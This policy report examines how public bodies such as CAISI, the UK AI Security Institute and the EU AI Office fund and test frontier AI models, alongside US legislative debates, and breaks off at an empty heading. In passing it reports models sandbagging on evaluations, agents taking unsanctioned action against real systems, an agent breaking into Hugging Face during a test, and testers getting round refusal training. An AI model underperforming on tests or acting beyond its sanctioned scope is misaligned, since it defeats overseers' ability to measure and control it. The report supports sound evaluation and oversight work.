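# One public body to fund and test advanced AI: design, precedents and limits

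## What it means for one body to fund and test

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. Developers run many of these tests themselves. Several governments have also set up technical offices to run their own, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. Most of these offices get access to an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

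US legislators disagree about whether developers should have that choice. In November 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, and a Republican colleague introduced a bill to require government review before release. President Trump's executive order of June 2, by contrast, sets up voluntary access and disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Congress has not settled the matter. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that cleared the House Science Committee in July had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, still called the shape of any AI legislation unclear.

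A single permanent public body with both the money for tests and the legal power to require them might settle the dispute, but only a legislature can create one, and the legislators are the people who disagree. The result would also depend heavily on which powers the body had, because "funding and testing" covers several quite different ones.

### What a test involves

UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the American developer Anthropic announced in April 2026, show the work behind a serious evaluation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how AISI tested the model's skill at hacking. Staff set it capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". It succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each challenge tests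 only one skill, so the institute had also built a simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, where an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview got ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It finished the attack in three of them and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

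Interpreting those numbers also takes skill. Scores were still rising at the token limit, so AISI expects that the model would have completed more steps with a higher limit. But the scores may overstate the model's ability against real defenses, because the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system. More generally, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models that use a shortcut to reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and models that underperform when tested, which is called sandbagging.

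Testing also requires computing, and the bill grows quickly when the model acts as an agent, working through many steps with tools. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through one set of software tasks at over $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested agents on AI research tasks in June and July 2026, estimated a mean cost per task of $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $3.90 for LongCat-2.0. These sums are small for a government, but they multiply when it runs each test ten times, on several versions of each model, for several models a year. The newest agent tests are already becoming too expensive for academics and other independent testers, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025).

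Money and talent do not get an outsider into an unreleased model, though. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three depths:

- With black-box access the tester sends prompts and reads the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, or the chance to train it further on the tester's own data.
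- White-box access opens up the model's internal workings in full, and can expose dangerous abilities that prompts alone miss.

Testing the version of a model on public sale is less useful, because its safeguards hide the full extent of what the model can do and because any harm may already be under way. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI, which is housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Useful access also requires enough time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

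### Which models count

Proposals for compulsory testing aim at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier as performance no more than a year behind the state of the art. Laws tend to set a threshold for compute instead, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's 2025 frontier law sets its threshold at more than 10^26 operations, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*).

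A government would rather regulate by capability, but it often learns what a model can do only after training or even release, as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Counting training operations gives it a proxy for capability that can trigger scrutiny before training starts. However, a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. When Belfield wrote, 10^26 operations was more than any training run had used, but the largest runs probably passed it in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Developers can also raise performance by using more computing power when the model answers, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and a count of training operations doesn't include that.

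### Four powers, and one release without each

A government that wants frontier models tested must assign four powers: paying for the tests, obtaining access to the models, setting the method and acting on the result. It can give all four to one institution or each to a different one.

In a hypothetical case, a developer called Corvid plans to release a model, Corvid 5, on 1 June. Nobody knows yet that the model can take over a corporate network from start to finish if it has a large token budget and its training to refuse such requests is overcome. An office with all four powers obtains a version without refusals in April, picks a suitable network simulation, runs it at length, sees the attack succeed and orders Corvid to fix the problem before release.

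Without the money, the office would keep its legal rights and still get the model, but it could afford only two attempts, each with a tenth of the token budget. The model would stall halfway, and the office would truthfully report that it saw no complete attack.

If the body has money but no access, its staff wait until Corvid 5 goes on sale on 1 June and buy a subscription. The model refuses their requests, and by the time somebody finds a way round the refusals, the public has had it for weeks.

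An office that has access to a model and the money to test it, but cannot set the method, may have to use a test chosen by Corvid. If that test were a multiple-choice exam on network security, for example, the model could score respectably even though the exam didn't measure the ability that matters.

Finally, suppose that the office does everything right but has no power to act. On 10 May it sends Corvid a report of a successful attack, and Corvid decides what to do. Corvid may well fix the fault. NIST says CAISI's agreements support "voluntary product improvements", and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. But Corvid's competitor may be launching in June, and Bengio and colleagues observe that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor.

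Outsiders can see some of these failures, such as an office having no access or a company ignoring its advice. But a test with too little money or the wrong method produces an official document that looks just like a clean result. Such a test is arguably worse than none, since ministers and customers may rely on the result.

A combined body is a permanent public technical body that controls money for evaluation and has testing authority, meaning the legal power to demand access, to test a model or supervise those who do, and to set the method. A legislature has to grant the power to act on the results separately, and can make that power strong or weak. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers hand over code, training data and model weights on request and would make deployment conditional on compliance, according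 to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Gottheimer's bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days for its review, with a possible 30 more. Release would generally depend on the developer following the agency's recommendations. However, the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk.

### Two ways to control money

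Funding authority also comes in two kinds. A body may have its own secure income to pay for staff, computers and tests. Or it may control what others spend on tests, by allocating their money or approving their budgets, without holding the money itself.

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two members of the US House published in June 2026, shows where the second kind of control would matter. It would have required large developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Auditors hired this way depend on the developer for their next contract, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that reduce that dependence. One option is for a public body to choose the auditor or approve the fee. Each kind of control is weak alone. An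 office with its own income but no say over developers' audits can run good tests while most of the money in the field goes elsewhere, and an office that approves other people's budgets with hardly any staff cannot judge whether those budgets are adequate.

In the United States a secure income is hard to get because Congress decides about money twice. An authorization is a law that permits a programme and often caps its spending. An appropriation is a separate law, usually annual, that provides the money. Press reports blur the two. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft bill would have "authorized" $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal 2027–2029, while Broadband Breakfast reported that the same bill would "fund" CAISI with $300 million over three years. The totals match, but "authorized" is the safer description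 because Congress could later appropriate all of the $100 million for a given year, part of it or none.

CAISI also shows the reverse case, an office that tests models even though, as FedScoop points out, Congress has not authorized it. But a cabinet secretary can easily change the basis on which it operates. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the office, which had been called the "AI Safety Institute", and CAISI has since renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect his directives.

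### What a permanent body keeps

A temporary commission could hold all these powers for a year, test a few models, publish its findings and dissolve. A standing body keeps its staff, methods and records, which is especially important when access windows are short. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or rerun failed tests, so they rely on existing tools. UK AISI already had a 32-step network when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but a commission that first met then would have had to build one before it could learn anything from it.

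Because AISI keeps a record of what it changed in its tests and when, it can tell which models' results are comparable. On the easier tasks, it can chart Mythos Preview alongside GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2022. Its results on the harder capture-the-flag tasks go back only to models from August 2025, and on the simulated network some older models ran with a tenth of the later token budget. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, slightly overstates this consistency when it credits AISI with running the same cyber tests since 2023 and so comparing models like for like. AISI describes tests that grew progressively harder over that period.

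### Why combine the powers, and why not

The main argument for putting money and testing authority in one body is that neither is enough alone. A legislature could pass a strict testing law but underfund the testers, and under a rule like Gottheimer's, which lets a developer go ahead after a missed deadline, very little testing would then happen. A funded body without a mandate can give advice, perhaps very good advice, but a developer can avoid it altogether by withholding the model.

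*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) assumes that mandates and budgets determine whether a government can carry out its commitments at all. The assumption is sensible but not a finding, because the framework scores what policies provide on paper and does not estimate outcomes. A more specific reason for one body to both fund and test is that setting a test method is partly a spending decision. For example, someone at UK AISI chose ten attempts and 100 million tokens. If one agency picks the method and another pays, the agency that pays can overrule the method by cutting the number of runs.

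However, if a single body's staff misjudge a test, or a government hostile to testing replaces its head, there may be no second institution able to notice. A single body also gives industry one target for capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, and any fees it collects from those firms would add a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues favour many private auditors, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee them, and its standards would need government approval. Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews.

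The two positions are closer than they seem, because a combined body need not run every test itself. It could control the funding and set the testing method while several competing laboratories, some with security clearances, run the tests. One team's mistakes would then be more likely to be found, but the risk of capture at the top would be unchanged.

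## The bodies that test AI today and the powers each lacks

None of the three best-known public testers of frontier models holds all four powers. CAISI and UK AISI have skilled staff and experience testing models, but they cannot demand a model or order a change to one. The EU AI Office can do both, but it has no secure income and buys in some of the expertise its tests would need.

### CAISI

CAISI has no law of its own. Its tasks are listed on a NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the office's new name, though its budget papers and the bills about it still use CAISI. The office makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, such as skill at hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, checks them for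 backdoors, and works on test methods with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies. It is also charged with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which has little to do with testing.

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' computer systems. That gives it about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff because it lasts only two years.

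NIST's own figure is slightly different. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's current budget at $11.0 million and the administration's request for fiscal 2027 at $28.0 million. That rise accounts for all the extra money NIST requested for AI. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions for all of its AI work and requests 34 more. CAISI does only part of that work, so it presumably has well under 93 staff.

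Hiring is difficult even with the money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing that people able to test models could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. He wants CAISI to recruit experts for "tours of duty", which would help fill posts but mean that experienced testers keep leaving. A House bill would establish the office in law with $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the office needs closer to $100 million.

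CAISI needs the developer's consent to test the leading American models, which are closed. Its most recent agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, provide for tests before release, according to NIST. It can test open-weight models, including Chinese ones, without consent, because anyone can download their trained parameters. It tested China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed another Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

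Government purchasing may give CAISI a little more leverage. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluation during procurement. A buyer can refuse an untested model, but the developer could still sell it to everyone else.

CAISI can report its findings to the developer and brief the rest of the government, but Transformer points out that neither has a legal duty to heed them. The government has ways to restrict a model and used some of them in 2026, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on what happened. The formal decision came from CAISI's own parent, the Commerce Department,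 but no rule connected the test to that decision.

A testing body without legal power can still put pressure on a developer by publishing its findings, but CAISI has largely lost this option too. In June the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments, according to Transformer, although NIST's page lists one for GLM-5.2, a model released in the middle of that month. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* still described the office as having stopped publishing its research.

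### UK AISI

UK AISI has no statutory mandate either, and it tests the models that companies choose to submit, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, reviews the AI rules of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions clause by clause. It identifies twelve binding British provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. None puts a duty on the company that provides a general-purpose model.

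The institute has much more money than its American counterpart. AP puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies around $80 million a year. Transformer reports that the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratio implies a little under $90 million if the comparison includes this year's share of the loan. If both of Transformer's ratios are right, the institute has up to twice as much money per person and can spend some of the difference on computing.

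Besides running the hacking tests on Mythos Preview, AISI staff attack models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), test whether safeguards hold, and run human uplift studies, which measure how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Schwab and colleagues found uplift testing in only two provisions in their whole sample, one of them in AISI's published approach to evaluations. In July 2026 the institute reported nineteen events, across ten of its own evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A public tester with the deepest access to a model therefore also needs the means to contain it.

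AISI's findings reach the public partly through system cards, which developers publish with a new model to describe its tests, faults and safeguards. The developer gives AISI an early version of the model, AISI reports what it finds, and the developer decides what to fix and what to put in the card. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

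Companies probably give a foreign government's testers this much freedom because the testers are useful. A fault costs less to fix before launch than after an attack, and a card that credits outside experts is more believable than one that reports only the company's own tests. AISI therefore has influence for as long as it finds things that developers miss, which takes money and talent. AISI and CAISI both depend on voluntary access, so legal powers can't explain why only AISI appears in the cards. However, CAISI may have privately reported faults that developers fixed without crediting it, which would weaken the comparison.

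AISI also has influence inside the British government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director used to be the chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. These links can carry a warning quickly to people with power, but they depend on who holds which job. The developer can still ignore a finding, keep it out of the card or decline to submit its next model. AISI could publish the finding itself, but as Schwab and colleagues note, it cannot force the developer to change the model.

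### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and gets its powers from the EU's AI Act. The Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents to the Office. Any model above the EU's compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its provider can try to rebut the presumption.

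These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Suppose that Corvid, the hypothetical developer, now sells Corvid 5 in Europe, and the Office suspects that the company tested it badly. Legally the powers belong to the Commission, and the Office does the work:

1. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Office can request the documents that Corvid must keep about its model, and any other information needed to check compliance. The request has to state its purpose and a deadline, and Corvid risks a fine if its answer is incomplete or misleading.
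2. If the documents are not enough, Article 92 allows an evaluation of the model itself. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. It may appoint independent experts for the job, and it can demand access through the model's programming interface or by deeper means, including the source code.
3. Article 93 covers what happens next. The Office can require Corvid to meet its obligations, to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first open talks with Corvid, and the Commission can make promises from those talks binding.
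4. Article 101 sets the fines, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is enough to incur one. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the ceiling would be €600 million.

CAISI and UK AISI have no comparable powers. But the Office begins with paperwork and evaluates a model only if it has a reason to. Schwab and colleagues class these as post-market powers, which apply to models already on sale. The Act requires no approval before release, so Corvid could launch on 1 June without waiting for a public test.

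The Office also has limited control over how developers test. It can choose the method for its own evaluations, but the most detailed instructions for developers' routine tests are in the EU's code of practice, which binds only the companies that sign it. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, removed the Commission's power to extend a code to everyone, and the EU has not yet adopted a harmonized technical standard for general-purpose models. According to Schwab and colleagues, the law also does not require developers to bring in outside testers.

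The Office relies partly on contractors for its own evaluations. It has hired METR, an American non-profit evaluator, to help with methods for assessing loss-of-control risk, the danger that people can no longer correct or stop a system. The contract is one of five the Office put out to tender, each for a different kind of systemic risk. METR also tests unreleased models under voluntary arrangements with developers, so the regulator and the companies it regulates draw on the same small pool of experts. The Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity, including for cybersecurity, by 2027. Until then, the Office may be unable to fully examine the models it has a legal right to access.

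The Office has no income of its own. It is part of a Commission department, and its posts and contracts compete with the Commission's other spending. The Act sets no minimum for either.

It is too early to say how firmly the Office will use its powers. Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile and points to repeated delays in carrying out the Act. A fine on a leading American company would test that view.

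| Power | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for tests | $10 million for fiscal 2026, plus a $10 million loan over two years | Roughly $80–90 million a year, judging by press comparisons with CAISI | A share of the Commission's budget, partly spent on outside experts |
| Obtaining models | By agreement, or by download if the weights are public | By agreement, or by download if the weights are public | Can compel access to models on the EU market |
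| Setting the method | Chooses its own tests, with no say over developers' tests | Chooses its own tests, with no say over developers' tests | Chooses its own tests; the code for developers' tests binds only signatories |
| Acting on a result | Can advise | Can advise and publish | Can require fixes, restrict or recall a model, and fine the provider |

### Testing bodies in other countries

The British arrangement is much more common than the European one. Schwab and colleagues chose twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and government guidance for rules on general-purpose AI. They recorded each relevant provision under one or more of four headings: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting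 uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a complete search under a heading found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

The search produced 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidance documents, strategies and bills. Only 85 of them, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of these 85, and ten jurisdictions have none.

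Evaluation has even less legal force. Sixteen jurisdictions have a total of 136 provisions on it, but only six are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. These two are the AI Act's testing duty and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act. (The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty, which doesn't match its own count.) Korea's threshold for special treatment is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet two further conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could therefore fall under the EU's strictest rules but outside Korea's. Most of the 136 provisions, 90 in all, provide for self-assessment.

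Eleven of the jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or similar evaluation body: the EU, Britain, Canada, Germany, France, Switzerland, India, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. Schwab and colleagues found that the EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies that can act on what it finds. South Korea imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers but gave its safety institute no enforcement powers.

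Most of these governments seem to have built the capacity to test first and put off deciding who must be tested. Of the 136 evaluation provisions, 23 set up institutes, toolkits or standards programmes without requiring anyone to be evaluated. Canada, for example, plans to expand its institute, but an expert interviewed there did not expect a general AI law. The same expert said Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers haven't signed it.

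However, formal powers are an imperfect guide to influence. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Japan also writes testing requirements into government purchasing, with one check before release and another after a major update. UK AISI's place in American system cards is another example of influence without legal force. Formal powers can also overstate influence, since a body may lack the staff or budget to use them, which the study did not record.

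The study is a working paper, and its authors warn against generalizing from their non-random sample. It leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, so the eleven bodies include UK AISI but not CAISI. The researchers also excluded defense and national security rules, which is a serious gap because governments may handle some of the most sensitive testing, on hacking and weapons, under those rules. They built their framework partly from the AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. These limits cast little doubt on the central finding about the ten powerless institutes, since a reader can check it against each institute's founding documents. The figure of 22% is less certain because it depends on how the researchers divided each text into provisions.

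### The closest to a combined body

Of the bodies that test AI today, the EU AI Office comes closest to having full testing authority. It has most of the necessary powers, including a legal right to access a model and the freedom to choose the methods for its own evaluations. It can also act on a bad result, which the definition of a combined body does not require.

The Office has neither a secure income nor control over what others spend on tests. It cannot make Corvid pay for an independent test, choose the tester or decide whether Corvid's testing budget is adequate. Its own evaluations depend on the Commission's budget and, for now, on outside experts. A legislature that wanted to give the Office the powers it lacks would also have to decide whether it should test models before release, because at present a developer can launch first and answer questions later. A developer also largely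 escapes the Office's powers if it keeps a model out of the EU market or uses it only inside its own American offices.

UK AISI may well be the better laboratory, with more money than CAISI and findings that developers already take seriously. Turning it into a combined body would take an act of Parliament that gave it a right of access to models and protected its budget. Even then, most of the models it tests would come from developers in the United States, where a British order would be hard to enforce. The American government has jurisdiction over those developers, but CAISI is the least well funded of the three offices.

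## Why mandatory testing has stalled in legislatures

Congress has argued about AI for seventeen months without passing a law that makes developers submit frontier models for testing. Much of the argument has been about state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on these laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That was a vote against preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The moratorium would have replaced most state AI laws with what Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls "essentially nothing", so a senator could easily have voted to remove it and still opposed a federal test.

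The Trump administration then moved against state laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It had cleared a committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

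Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April changed the mood in the White House, and by late May the administration had an order on frontier models ready to sign. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed the signing. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026) says the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

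Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The clause disclaiming mandatory licensing only limits how officials may interpret the order, and Congress could still pass a licensing law.

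Ten days later the administration did something close to licensing anyway when it imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. Formally, the controls barred only foreign nationals from using the model.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, between those two events, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. Obernolte had long wanted preemption, and Trahan accepted it in exchange for real duties for developers.

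The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which it defined as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations would have cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The draft would also have established CAISI in law, moved it out of NIST and had it write binding rules for the private auditors.

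Even so, the draft would not have created a combined body, and CAISI's authorities would have ended after three years. The draft, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), lists assessing AI systems among CAISI's duties but refers there to "publicly available or voluntarily provided information". A developer would have had to accept an audit, but apparently not a government test of an unreleased model.

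The draft's opponents mostly attacked its treatment of the states. For three years it would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. No existing preemption law uses that phrase, according to Bullock, so it was unclear which state laws would survive. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the clause to challenge their laws in court. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), although three of them had put their names to it. The trade group NetChoice generally supported the effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime". Neither sponsor appeared to have the backing of party leaders.

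Bullock considers the draft's safety provisions the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but he thinks the preemption clause makes the whole bill harmful. He expects that most safety groups would have dropped their opposition if the clause had clearly overridden only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. This is a guess, and Bullock wants a deal, but it fits the groups' public statements, in which they objected more to preemption than to audits.

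### From the Hugging Face breach to the November outlines

In July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Two days later, on 23 July, House members introduced two bills.

One was the FRONTIER Act, in which Obernolte and Trahan reworked the safety provisions of their draft. It would have displaced state rules for developers on only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It would have left in place state laws that protect minors or regulate how people use AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

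The other was the AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require operators of the most expensive systems to keep the ability to shut them down. But it covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it.

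In September OpenAI itself called for mandatory national safety requirements, according to the journalist Courtney Rozen. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said that only one bill had a chance before 2027. The Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had written the bill but not released it. Asked about it that month, Thune told reporters he doubted that it would get "any traction".

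The White House offered companies an alternative to legislation. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that September, under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord is voluntary but does not rule out later regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). By signing, the companies accepted outside checks in principle, but the government still cannot force them to comply.

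After the Democrats' victory in November, House members published two competing outlines on the 19th. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, described a SAFE AI Act with compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could go further. Trahan's outline rewrote the FRONTIER Act so that it too would displace only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues noted that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Lieu is drafting a third bill, on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would also set a minimum that states could exceed.

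By 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on any of these. They disagreed on five issues, and a lawmaker who agrees with a bill's sponsors on four may still vote against it because of the fifth.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

House Speaker Mike Johnson says that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium on development would lose the United States its edge over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him alongside Trump, who claims that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. Johnson's point about China is an objection to a moratorium, a much stronger measure than mandatory testing. Trump's argument is better, because the government took Fable 5 offline without a new law.

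However, the same episode is the best argument for a statute. The government seems to have been surprised by a risk and then used export controls, which Congress did not design for AI models. Bullock points out that Anthropic got no due process. In August, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A developer that fears a sudden order has reason to want a mandatory test with published rules.

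Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican behind the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, argues for mandatory testing without attacking the industry or the president. He is glad that the administration does some testing informally, and wants "a little more process around it" so that the testing continues. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent testing as part of a strong federal standard. The two could probably agree that some form of testing should be mandatory, but they might have different forms in mind, since a law can require a developer to hire an auditor without giving government testers access to the model.

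### Whether federal rules displace state ones

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), makes the industry's case for a single national rulebook. Conflicting state requirements can make compliance impossible. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), which covers a debate on 1 December, reports that some online safety laws require firms to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do it. Small firms find such conflicts hardest to handle. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumed.

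The argument that state laws create a patchwork is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. According to Bullock, the transparency sections of the California, New York and Illinois laws are substantially identical, so a developer that complies with one has little more to do to comply with the others. That could change as more states pass laws.

Fiefia, the Utah Republican, replied to Schruers in the same debate that states can try different approaches, and that a three-year freeze is too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Yet he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, divided responsibility in roughly the same way. Jacobs and Lieu insist that a state may set stricter rules on catastrophic risk than Congress does, but this remains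 in dispute.

The floor makes a majority harder to assemble. The industry and many Republicans would get preemption in exchange for audits and tests. With a floor, a developer takes on the federal duties and still faces any stricter state law, so it has much less reason to support the bill. Trahan's rewrite may therefore win over the Democrats who disliked her draft but lose the Republican who co-wrote that draft.

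### Which department tests, and which committee decides

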